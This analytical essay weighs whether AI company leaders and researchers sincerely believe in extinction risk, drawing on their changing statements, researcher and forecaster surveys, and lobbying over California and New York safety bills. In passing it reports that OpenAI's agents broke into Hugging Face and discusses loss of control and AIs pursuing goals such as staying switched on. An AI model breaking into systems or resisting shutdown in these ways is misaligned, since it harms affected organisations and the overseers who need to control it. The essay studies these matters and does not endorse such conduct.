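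### How their words changed

Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* collects several of the leaders' statements. Its author, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, wrote it after Altman asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric" about AI. The table adds other statements and gives each leader's position at the time.

| Leader and date | What he said | His position at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, early 2015 | Superhuman AI is probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival | Ran Y Combinator; OpenAI did not exist |
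| Altman, May 2023 | Signed the statement on extinction risk | Head of OpenAI, six months after ChatGPT's release |
| Altman, September 2024 | Predicted enormous prosperity in *The Intelligence Age*; gave disruption to jobs as an example of harm | Raising billions from investors |
| Altman, June 2025 | Wrote that the "takeoff has started" and that life would get better | Turning OpenAI into a more conventional company |
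| Altman, April 2026 | "The fear and anxiety about AI is justified" | OpenAI worth $852 billion; an attacker had just firebombed his home |
| Altman, September 2026 | Agreed that AI development should slow down | OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face; its share listing was slipping |
| Amodei, October 2013 | Debated the danger with MIRI, often as the sceptic | Postdoctoral researcher in biophysics |
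| Amodei, July 2017 | Feared an arms race between AI companies | Safety researcher at OpenAI |
| Amodei, October 2024 | Described cured diseases and rapid growth in *Machines of Loving Grace*, while still warning of risks | Head of Anthropic, which needed investors |
| Amodei, January 2026 | "Humanity needs to wake up" | Head of a much larger Anthropic |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Called for slower development | About to publish Anthropic's prospectus |
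| Musk, 2014 | "We are summoning the demon" | Ran Tesla and SpaceX |
| Musk, February 2023 | Told Altman privately that "the fate of civilization is at stake" | About to launch xAI |
| Musk, April 2026 | Testified that AI might kill everyone | Owner of xAI, by then part of SpaceX |
| Hassabis, May 2023 | Signed the statement on extinction risk | Head of Google DeepMind |
| Hassabis, October 2023 | Said that AI's risks deserve to be taken as seriously as climate change | The same |

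### Altman

Altman's tone changed the most. In 2015 he wrote that a superhuman AI might wipe people out while pursuing some other goal. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he promised that "we'll all get better stuff".

He may have changed his mind because of new evidence. Between those two essays, OpenAI released increasingly capable models and learned to correct many of their faults, and none of them caused a catastrophe, which could have reassured an honest person. But according to Farrow and Marantz, Altman admitted in 2025 that nobody had solved the alignment problem, which he compared to algorithms that tempt people to waste time on Instagram. He also said that the rapid climb towards superintelligence had begun. On his 2015 view, starting that climb without a solution was the thing to fear. He may have learned something that made it less frightening, but he doesn't say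 what in the quoted passages.

A change of audience explains more. In 2015 he was addressing technologists and people who might fund or join a safety-minded lab, while by 2025 he was also addressing customers, investors and governments. On a podcast in 2025, with much the same evidence and the same stake as in his other statements that year, he compared building superhuman AI to the Manhattan Project and imagined scientists asking, "what have we done?" If his tone varied so much within a year, a gradual change of belief can't be the whole explanation.

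Altman's stake had grown too, though less simply than critics sometimes suggest. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that he testified to holding only an indirect interest in OpenAI, through Y Combinator. Brockman had far more obvious financial reasons to play down the danger. But Altman's position and reputation depended on OpenAI's success, and several of the *New Yorker*'s sources thought power motivated him more than anything else.

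Mowshowitz concludes that Altman emphasised the risks when this was useful to him and played them down when it wasn't. He also thinks Altman probably stayed candid for longer than was good for business, but isn't sure, because candour helped OpenAI keep its staff. When employees reward a leader for sounding worried, it is hard to tell whether he is being honest or strategic.

Events in 2026 fit the pattern less well. In April, after a man threw a Molotov cocktail at his house, Altman said that people's fear of AI was justified and asked everyone to calm down. His wish to protect his family is enough to explain the call for calm. A few days later Platformer reported a memo in which OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff that Anthropic had built its story on "fear" and that "our positive message will win over time". She was writing to motivate her own sales force, so the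 memo is good evidence that OpenAI then thought optimism sold better than alarm.

By September Altman was supporting a slowdown. The attack on Hugging Face was new evidence, and it involved his own company's agents. He also faced pressure from a frightened public and a worried staff, and possible liability if something worse happened. All three explanations predict the change, so it is weak evidence for any one of them over the others.

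Altman's record supports the claim that he understated the danger in 2024 and 2025, at least by his own earlier standard. It gives little support to the claim that he invented his fear in 2015 to sell a product. A risk estimate he made privately in 2024 or 2025 would settle whether he was deceiving the public or himself, but neither the trial nor the investigation is known to have produced one.

### Amodei

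Alexander's claim that the leaders gave "the exact same warnings" before they had companies is only partly true of Amodei. On 27 October 2013 he met Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and the graduate student Jacob Steinhardt to discuss MIRI's strategy. Amodei took seriously the idea that an AI could end the world, but he disagreed with Yudkowsky about how likely some routes to disaster were.

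Yudkowsky described an AI that makes people happy because its real goal is to make them smile. Once it became powerful enough, it would stop bothering with happiness and cover the world in smiling faces. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), an edited transcript, Amodei objected that an AI would need a detailed understanding of people to make them smile, so it would be strange for its goal to be so crude. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would understand the difference, but its programmers would have misunderstood what it wanted.

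Amodei also suggested that many potentially world-ending AIs would first make crippling mistakes about how the world works, so there might be "some correlation" between an AI being safe and working at all. Yudkowsky answered that an AI could work without being safe, even though a safe AI has to work. MIRI's (2014) summary of the meeting lists several other disagreements. For example, Amodei and Steinhardt thought it should not be too hard to examine the internal state of an AI that only answered questions, while Yudkowsky expected such systems to be opaque at first.

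The transcript is therefore relevant to Amodei's optimism as well as his fear. The head of an AI company would like to believe that safety and usefulness go together, and that researchers can look inside a model to check what it is doing. Amodei held early versions of both beliefs when he was a biophysicist with no company, so Anthropic's revenue can't have created them, though it could make him slower to give them up.

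By 2017 he was more concerned about competition. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview that Alexander quotes, he said OpenAI's technical safety team consisted of himself and one colleague, with a third due to join. He worried about whether AI organisations would keep cooperating on safety as more entered the field. That year he hired Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories that would work with an international body. Hedley recalled that Brockman kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?"

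Amodei may have become more worried because of new evidence, since he now worked inside the industry and could see how its leaders behaved. His modest new stake could also explain the change, because a safety researcher gains influence when colleagues take danger seriously. But his trophy for Achiam and his fight over the Microsoft contract took place inside OpenAI and did little to advertise it.

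Amodei's biggest change was in what he did about racing. Three years after worrying about more organisations joining the field, he left OpenAI to start another one. One reason appears in his notes, where he had concluded that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself". If that judgment was sound, leaving made sense, and a separate company may have seemed the only way to do the work safely. The judgment was also convenient for someone who wanted to run his own company. Several other senior people, including Sutskever, came to distrust Altman, which makes it more likely that Amodei was responding to real evidence but doesn't show that the world needed a new competitor.

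In October 2024 Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about how much good powerful AI could do. He wrote that most people underestimated both the benefits and the risks, and that he had said little about the benefits before, partly to avoid sounding like a propagandist. Anthropic needed investors at the time, so a critic might say he had begun promoting AI to attract them. In January 2026 he published a long essay about the dangers, and in September, when Anthropic was worth far more than in 2024, he asked the industry to slow down.

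This sequence is hard to explain by his financial stake alone. If a growing fortune makes leaders play down the danger, he should have become quieter between 2024 and 2026. If it makes them play up the danger, the hopeful essay of 2024 is hard to explain. A critic could say that he courted investors with hope in one year and fear in another, but would then need some independent reason to think that investors' tastes had reversed. The advances of 2026, including models that could find serious security flaws by themselves, explain his greater alarm more simply. His record mostly suggests that he means what he says about the danger, but it doesn't show whether he deceives himself about his company's part in it.

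### Hassabis and Musk

Hassabis's message has been steadier. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders asked Google to set up an ethics board, and he has since described AI as both enormously beneficial and seriously risky. Sacks also blames him, along with Amodei, for the plan to test models before release. His message stayed steady as his stake grew, which is mild evidence that he is sincere. But he has worked at Google for most of this period, and the trial revealed little about what he says in private because it was about OpenAI.

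Musk was warning the public about AI in 2014, before OpenAI or xAI existed, and his words have hardly changed since. Roytburg reports that in February 2023, after Altman complained that Musk's public attacks on OpenAI hurt, Musk apologised for being hurtful but added that civilisation's fate was at stake. He was writing privately to someone he had no need to impress, and he said much the same in court three years later. This consistency is good evidence against the theory that he made up the danger to sell AI.

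His behaviour changed, though. He founded OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, tried to move its work into Tesla, and then launched xAI as a profit-making company. Under cross-examination he agreed that for-profit AI companies, including xAI, create a safety risk. While the jury was out of the room, Gonzalez Rogers remarked that he was creating a company "in the exact same space" despite these risks. Learning that OpenAI and Google were even less trustworthy than he feared could explain the change. But at each stage he chose a laboratory under his own control, which is also what someone who wanted power and money would have chosen.

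## Whether people without a commercial stake judge the risk differently

Emails and journals can help show whether Altman or Musk meant what he said, but not what either would have believed if he had never run an AI company. The views of people with no money in AI give a rough indication. These people should be more worried than the industry if money makes it understate the risk, and less worried if money makes it exaggerate.

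### The largest survey

The survey that Alexander cites comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. For its latest round, in December 2024, it emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published in 2023 at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), 2,052 people replied, about 10 per cent, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. The results came out in September 2026.

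Researchers estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The mean answer was 18.3 per cent. The median was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of researchers gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

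The survey question covers both extinction and a future in which people survive but permanently lose power, and some respondents may have thought the second much more likely. People often leave out the second outcome when they repeat the answer. Aaron Scher of MIRI, for example, told TVW that the median researcher sees roughly a 10 per cent chance that AI "kills us all".

Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 per cent is not unusual among these answers. About half the researchers gave at least 10 per cent, and a quarter gave at least 25 per cent. According to Astral Codex Ten, 72 per cent also wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. Since most of the researchers were academics, their answers are good evidence that someone can hold Amodei's view without owning an AI company. They don't show that industry and academia agree, because an overall average combines the two groups. The survey's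 organisers also think it probably under-represents staff at frontier developers, who now publish less at the conferences it drew on.

The low response rate is a more serious problem. A reader of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), which summarises the previous round, objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the survey. The response rate in that round was 15 per cent. If only 20 per cent of the people who didn't reply to the latest round would have put the risk at 10 per cent or more, the share among everyone invited would be about 23 per cent, compared with 51 per cent among those who replied.

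*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) provides an extreme case of self-selection. It put a similar question to the audience at a Harvard event about extinction risk from AI, and even before the event began, the median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent. The event took place more than two years after AI Impacts' 2023 survey and the wording differed slightly, but people who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most. Researchers invited by email had less reason to self-select in this way.

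Wording can also change the results. In the latest round, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, they gave 2098, although the two achievements sound nearly the same. Answers about extinction varied less. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that in 2023, between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

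### Comparing industry with academia

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) separated respondents by employer. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 took part. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for six of the statements.

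| Statement | Industry | Academia | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 3.57 | 3.27 | 1.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 3.50 | 3.09 | 2.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 3.71 | 3.95 | 4.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 2.93 | 3.18 | 1.86 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 2.71 | 2.93 | 1.29 |
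| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 1.86 | 2.29 | 2.14 |

In the first three rows, industry staff were less concerned than academics, which fits the theory that a commercial stake makes people complacent. The last three rows contradict it. Industry staff were slightly less likely than academics to think AGI too distant to matter or easy to switch off, and were the least likely of any group to call safety work a waste of time. A commercial motive should have pushed all six answers in the same direction.

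These differences between industry and academia mean little because so few industry staff took part. Field says they made up 16.3 per cent of respondents, or about 18 of 111, but his printed averages are consistent with only 14 industry respondents and seven safety researchers, probably because some people stopped before the end. With 14 people, changing one answer from 5 to 1 would lower industry's average by 0.29, almost the whole gap of 0.30 on the first statement. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for that gap runs from about −0.4 to +1.0, so academics in general could easily be the more dismissive group.

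Field's response rate was also about 10 per cent, and non-response could create a difference between employers where none exists. For example, half of academics and half of industry staff might think the risk overstated, with 10 per cent of those people replying in each group. If worried academics were keen to be heard, 20 per cent of them might reply, while worried industry staff might fear their employer's press office and reply at a rate of only 5 per cent. The survey would then find that 33 per cent of academics and 67 per cent of industry staff think the risk overstated.

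The seven safety researchers differ from everyone else by much more than chance would explain, even for so small a group. But most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the study, and people apply to such a programme because they already think AI is dangerous. The researchers' careers also now depend on other people sharing that view.

Field prefers a non-financial explanation, which is that many AI experts don't know the arguments. He asked about "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Sixty-three per cent of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name. He also asked about "scalable oversight", ways of supervising systems that become more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew that term well, 15 per cent thought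 we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the others.

Unfamiliarity with safety concepts may explain some of the doubt, but probably not much. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was only 0.23, so one accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. Causation could also run the other way, because someone who finds the danger silly has little reason to learn the vocabulary. Field's own experiment gives his explanation little support. He randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short passages, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell about the difficulty of aligning AI with human values, and their opinions hardly changed, though a five-minute excerpt is a weak test of what a year's reading might do. Unfamiliarity also explains the gap between safety researchers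 and everyone else better than any gap between industry and academia, since few people in industry or academia knew terms such as instrumental convergence.

### Forecasters with no career in AI

Academics who study AI still have a professional stake in its importance. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Such people might expect greater benefits and greater dangers than an outsider would.

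The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 included people further removed from the field. The non-profit Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 experts on various threats to humanity and 89 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records of predicting events such as elections and wars. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, describes the two groups as roughly an order of magnitude apart. News reports sometimes give only the AI experts' figure. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, for example, gives the tournament's result as "near 3 per cent".

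In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, participants forecast alone and then argued in teams for several months, with rewards for persuasive explanations, but the gap between subject experts and superforecasters barely narrowed. In 2024 the institute published a study in which 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics looked together for the sources of their disagreement. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. The two groups also looked for events before 2030 that would bring their estimates closer, but one of the best they found was expected to close the gap by only about one percentage point. They agreed much more about the next thousand years, for which the worried group gave a 40 per cent chance of severe harm from AI and the sceptics gave 30 per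 cent.

Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. An AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025; superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance of this happening by 2025, and experts had given 8.6 per cent. Both groups underestimated AI's progress, but the superforecasters underestimated it more, which is a reason to trust their low estimate of extinction risk less. However, the institute found little relationship between how accurate individual participants had been and how much they worried about extinction.

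If superforecasters count as experts, the tournament counts against Alexander's claim that experts outside the companies are as worried as those inside. The superforecasters had less money and professional pride at stake in AI than anyone else in these studies, and they were the least worried, though they also knew less about AI. The tournament counts equally against treating a large disagreement as a sign of bias, because few of the participants had AI shares to protect and their estimates still differed by a factor of eight.

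Smaller polls show the same spread among people outside the industry. Svenska Dagbladet, a Swedish newspaper, asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI was to cause extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology put the chance at 60 to 80 per cent. Other respondents called the risk low and the evidence very weak, and some refused to guess because too little is known. In October 2026 the technology publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers whether self-improving AI could pose a major risk to humanity within five years. According to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30 per cent found this very plausible and 8 per cent found it not at all plausible. However, "major risk" could mean many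 things short of extinction.

### People who left and people who stayed

Survey respondents give up nothing by stating an opinion, but some AI researchers have given up jobs or shares because of their alarm about extinction risk. The table compares these researchers with colleagues who stayed and with people who left but are not alarmed.

| Person | Connection to AI companies | Stated view |
|---|---|---|
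| Geoffrey Hinton | Left Google in 2023 | A 10 per cent chance of extinction, possibly within a decade, is not unreasonable |
| Yoshua Bengio | Academic | AI could have a catastrophic impact |
| Yann LeCun | Formerly at Meta; now runs his own AI company | Risk below 1 per cent |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Left OpenAI in 2024 | About 80 per cent |
| Jacob Coxon | Left Anthropic in September 2026 | Humanity will more likely than not lose control of AI |
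| Geoffrey Irving | Formerly at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50 per cent |
| Evan Hubinger | Still at Anthropic | More than 10 per cent within a decade |
| Neel Nanda | Still at Google DeepMind | At least 10 per cent |
| Heidy Khlaaf | Formerly at OpenAI; now at the AI Now Institute | Claims about extinction need to be falsifiable |

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for the work that led to modern AI, so ignorance of the technology can't explain why they disagree about the risk. LeCun is the only one of the three who isn't worried and the only one who runs an AI company, which fits the theory that money makes people complacent. He was dismissing the danger long before he founded the company, but he already had a commercial stake then because he worked for Facebook.

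Hinton also worked for Google for a decade, but his pay didn't prevent him from changing his mind, since he became alarmed while still employed there. His departure is weaker evidence of sincerity than a young engineer's would have been, because he was 75 and Google had bought his start-up ten years earlier. His estimates of the risk have also varied. Alexander quotes a range of 10 to 50 per cent, while the figure in the table comes from a BBC interview quoted in NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*

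Bengio had no company to leave, but he risked losing the pride he had taken in his work for decades. Alexander quotes him saying he regretted that work. Psychologists who think identity drives motivated reasoning more than money would find this impressive, because people seldom want to believe that their life's work may be a disaster. Bengio has since founded a non-profit that tries to build safer AI, so he now has some stake in the danger being real.

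Coxon spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, and Alexander thinks he probably gave up millions of dollars in shares when he resigned. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports a post in which Coxon denied that the warnings were "a marketing stunt" and said that many executives and senior researchers choose moderate words for the press but express fear in private. If he is right, industry leaders understate what they believe. But he wants the companies to slow down, and he named nobody in the post, so readers have to trust his account of conversations they can't check.

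On 5 October Coxon repeated his warning to the New York City Council, where representatives of the companies also testified. One exchange bears on his claim about moderate language. According to The Indian Express, Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI could not put a number on the risk, and said it didn't matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1, 10 or 20 per cent because none of these was remotely acceptable. A company that wanted to hide its researchers' fears might answer like that, but so might someone who honestly thought every estimate in that range led to the same policy.

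Some people speak out while still working at an AI company, as Hubinger did when he publicly supported Coxon. The non-profit Palisade Research has published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, including Irving and Nanda. Nanda called his own figure absurdly high and said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. In SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invites viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

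The people in the table who left and remain alarmed mostly give higher figures than Hubinger and Nanda. A salary may have lowered the estimates of those who stayed, or the most frightened people may have left. Their statements also concern different outcomes, since Coxon was talking about loss of control and Hubinger about extinction within ten years.

Paul Christiano's career allows a comparison between his views outside OpenAI and after his return. He left in 2021 to start a research non-profit and later gave a 50 per cent chance of doom soon after AI reaches human level. In September 2026 he warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. By November he was on OpenAI's board. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should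 they be?* (2026) later quoted him, speaking in a personal capacity, as seeing a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. Returning to OpenAI did not make him sound reassuring, but OpenAI may have wanted him on the board because he was known to worry.

### Who leaves and who joins

The share of a company's researchers who worry about extinction can fall even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 researchers are worried, and each year 15 per cent of the worried researchers and 5 per cent of the others leave. If the company replaces everyone who leaves, and one in ten recruits is worried, only about 113 of the 1,000 will be worried after five years. An outsider who compared surveys from the first and last years might wrongly conclude that money had corrupted the staff.

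A company with a reputation for caution may instead attract employees who are already worried about AI. A critic might then wrongly conclude that they were exaggerating the risk to promote the product.

The public also hears from an unusual sample of the people who leave AI developers. An engineer who moves to a bank for better pay has no reason to announce that she doesn't expect AI to cause human extinction. Palisade admits that its interviews are unrepresentative, since it approached people through its own contacts, most of those who agreed had something to say, and many came from safety teams. Not everyone with a safety background is alarmed. Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims, unlike religious ones, must be open to proof or disproof. Supporters of Coxon's warning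 seldom count Khlaaf among the people who left frontier developers. Her current employer campaigns about AI's present harms, which gives her a different stake.

Not all the warnings from outside the companies are independent of each other. Mother Jones calls the non-profits that dominate AI safety "a small world" and notes that Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra of METR, who has given similar warnings.

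### Asking language models

Kauk put the 2023 version of AI Impacts' question to 241 language models from 33 developers, five times at every reasoning setting each model offered, with web access turned off. Language models have no commercial stake of their own, but a company that wanted to reassure the public could train its models to give low estimates.

The median estimate was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of models fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. For the 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question, that range was 0 to 70 per cent. More expensive models produced higher estimates, from about 7 per cent for the cheapest to 13 per cent for the most expensive. Loss of control was the main cause of catastrophe in 88 per cent of the answers.

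Estimates varied little with where the developer was based. After adjusting for price, release date and other differences, Kauk found that Chinese companies' models gave odds of catastrophe about 25 per cent higher than American ones did, enough to raise an estimate of 10 per cent to about 12. A joint test of all the regions was not statistically significant at the usual level (p = 0.069).

The agreement between models adds almost nothing to the evidence about extinction. Kauk thinks the models probably repeat an average of what people have written, and 18 per cent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. But the match with the 10 per cent median in AI Impacts' latest survey may be a coincidence, because about half the models came out at least six months before AI Impacts published it.

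The comparison by region also reveals little about commercial motives. Anthropic and Meta are both American, but Anthropic's chief executive warns about extinction and Meta's plays it down. A better test would compare the two companies' models, allowing for differences in price and capability. If Meta's models gave consistently lower estimates, its leaders' attitude might have influenced their training, intentionally or not. Kauk's published data would allow this comparison.

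## What companies did when rules or a pause were proposed

Since 2024, AI companies have had to decide whether to back safety laws, whether to keep promises to pause, and when to train and release new models. These decisions can be better evidence of what company leaders believe than their speeches, but only if the safer choice meant giving up money or freedom.

Three kinds of chief executive might warn the public about extinction. A believer means it and will accept a loss to reduce the danger. A self-deceiver also means it, but sincerely finds something wrong with any particular law or pause that would hurt her company. A cynic thinks the danger is negligible and mentions it when doing so is profitable. Choices that could lose the company money help distinguish believers from cynics more than from self-deceivers, because some laws really are badly written and a believer would oppose those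 too.

### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047 covered AI models that took more than 10^26 calculations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a weapon that causes mass casualties or a cyberattack that does at least $500 million in damage. California's attorney general could have sued companies that broke the rules.

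In May 2023 Altman asked a US Senate committee for a federal agency that would license the most capable models. OpenAI nevertheless opposed SB 1047, which required less than a licence. In an August 2024 letter to Wiener, Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and that such rules should come from the federal government. Wiener answered that the bill covered any company doing business in California, so companies couldn't avoid it by leaving the state, and that Kwon had not criticised any of its provisions. Kokotajlo and William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, complained in a public letter that Altman called for regulation but opposed it once it was proposed.

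Congress had no comparable bill close to passing, so in practice Kwon was asking for no law. A believer could reasonably prefer one national law to fifty state ones, but would more likely have suggested amendments. The letter fits a cynic who had already received credit for requesting regulation, or a self-deceiver who liked regulation in general. Altman may also have become less worried. Lovely, in Obsolete, quotes him as saying in November 2023, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct."

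Google and Meta opposed the bill too. Meta argued that a developer who publishes a model can't control how others use it, so liability would discourage open release. That is true, although someone who feared that strangers would use open models to kill large numbers of people would count it in the bill's favour. Meta's leaders had never claimed to be very afraid, so their opposition is little evidence of whether they were sincere. But they had long worried about legislators. Lovely cites the journalist Cade Metz's account of Zuckerberg's 2014 dinner with Musk, in which Zuckerberg didn't want policymakers to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm with AI.

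In July 2024 Anthropic told the legislature that it could support the bill only with amendments. It wanted the state to punish companies after a catastrophe instead of policing their precautions beforehand. It also asked legislators to drop plans for a new state agency and a rule that cloud companies must check who their big customers are. Legislators made many of the changes. Amodei then wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", adding that he was not certain.

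Critics from the AI safety community thought this was too little. *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* says that Anthropic "for the most part, didn't even support" the bill. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses the company of presenting itself as a supporter of strict oversight while opposing independent agencies, whistleblower protections and enforcement before harm occurs. It also connects Anthropic's objection to customer checks with the interests of Amazon, Anthropic's investor and cloud supplier.

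Anthropic's objection to enforcement before harm is the hardest part of its record to reconcile with its warnings. The company argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so the state should penalise bad outcomes and let developers experiment. This makes sense for a harm the developer would survive, but not for extinction, which would leave nobody to enforce the penalty. Someone who believed the warnings could still have made the argument if they were thinking mainly about smaller disasters, or if they thought a weaker bill was more likely to become law, but it would also have appealed to someone who was deceiving themselves about the risk.

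Elon Musk publicly backed California's SB 1047, which would have covered his company xAI, and more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Governor Newsom to sign it. The employees risked annoying their managers, but Musk risked less because xAI was then well behind OpenAI and the bill would have burdened both companies.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He said it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and so could give the public a false sense of security. Lovely thinks Newsom gave in to political and industry pressure.

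### Later laws and election money

A year later Newsom signed a milder bill by Wiener, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation, but it doesn't require outside audits. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before Newsom signed. OpenAI asked the governor to treat companies that had joined certain federal or European arrangements as already complying with California's rules. Anthropic was already publishing a safety plan, so it gave up very little by supporting a bill that made its competitors do the same, and it would have endorsed the bill whether it was sincere, self-deceived or cynical.

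New York's RAISE Act was stricter as first written, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said in June 2025 that the fines were a real risk to smaller companies. The Effective Altruism Forum post calls this clearly false. The bill applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train their models, which few small companies have done. Clark may have misread the bill or expected it to eventually cover smaller developers, but his error was also convenient for Anthropic. The company welcomed the law after Governor Hochul signed a weakened version.

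The companies divided more sharply over whether federal law should override state laws. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from the hundreds of AI bills that states were considering. When Congress debated a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws that summer, Amodei opposed it in the *New York Times*, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. His position went slightly against Anthropic's interests, since the ban would have freed Anthropic and its competitors from the same rules, and opposing it put him at odds with an administration that buys AI.

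According to federal disclosure filings, OpenAI's spending on lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta, a far larger company, spent more than $24 million in 2024. The filings list the bills and subjects that lobbyists discussed, but not what the lobbyists asked for. So they can't be used to test Samin's most serious allegation, that Anthropic's representatives say little more about extinction to officials in private than OpenAI's do. To check it, he tells readers to ask the officials.

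Election spending is more revealing because the committees take sides. Leading the Future, a political committee launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, wants a light national framework in place of state laws. It campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Its main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Meta set up its own committee in California. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

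Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's. Someone who thought AI might kill everyone would be unlikely to pay for a campaign against a legislator because he had written a safety law, though Brockman may simply believe that state laws are a poor way to regulate AI. Anthropic's gift is evidence in the other direction, although $20 million was less than a thousandth of the $30 billion it raised from investors that month.

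In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes one rule the company wants, which would require developers to publish measures of how much their AI speeds up the development of better AI. OpenAI had already begun publishing its own, including an estimate that agents' success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. As with Anthropic and SB 53, the rule would mainly require other developers to do what OpenAI already did.

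A company also risks little by asking for a law that has no chance of passing. President Trump had shown almost no interest in regulating AI, so in September a cynical company could have demanded strict rules without much fear of having to obey them. The demand became riskier in November, when Democrats wary of data centres swept the midterm elections, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Trump could still veto a bill, but companies that kept asking for one were now more likely to get it.

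### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company promised to pause development if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards to handle. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* calls this the only commitment in the policy that bound the company. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published a third version without that promise. The new version has safety goals that the company grades itself on, regular risk reports, and outside review in some cases.

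Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop on its own while competitors raced ahead. The company also said governments had done less about AI safety than it had hoped. But it said it would delay development if it had a significant lead and thought the risk of catastrophe was serious.

Someone who believed in the extinction risk could have made this decision, because keeping the promise might increase the danger if a pause only let a less careful company take the lead. But Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, and it made the promise knowing that they might not stop. By 2026 its models were much closer to the point at which the promise would have constrained it, and someone engaged in self-deception would be likely to find weaknesses in the promise at about that time.

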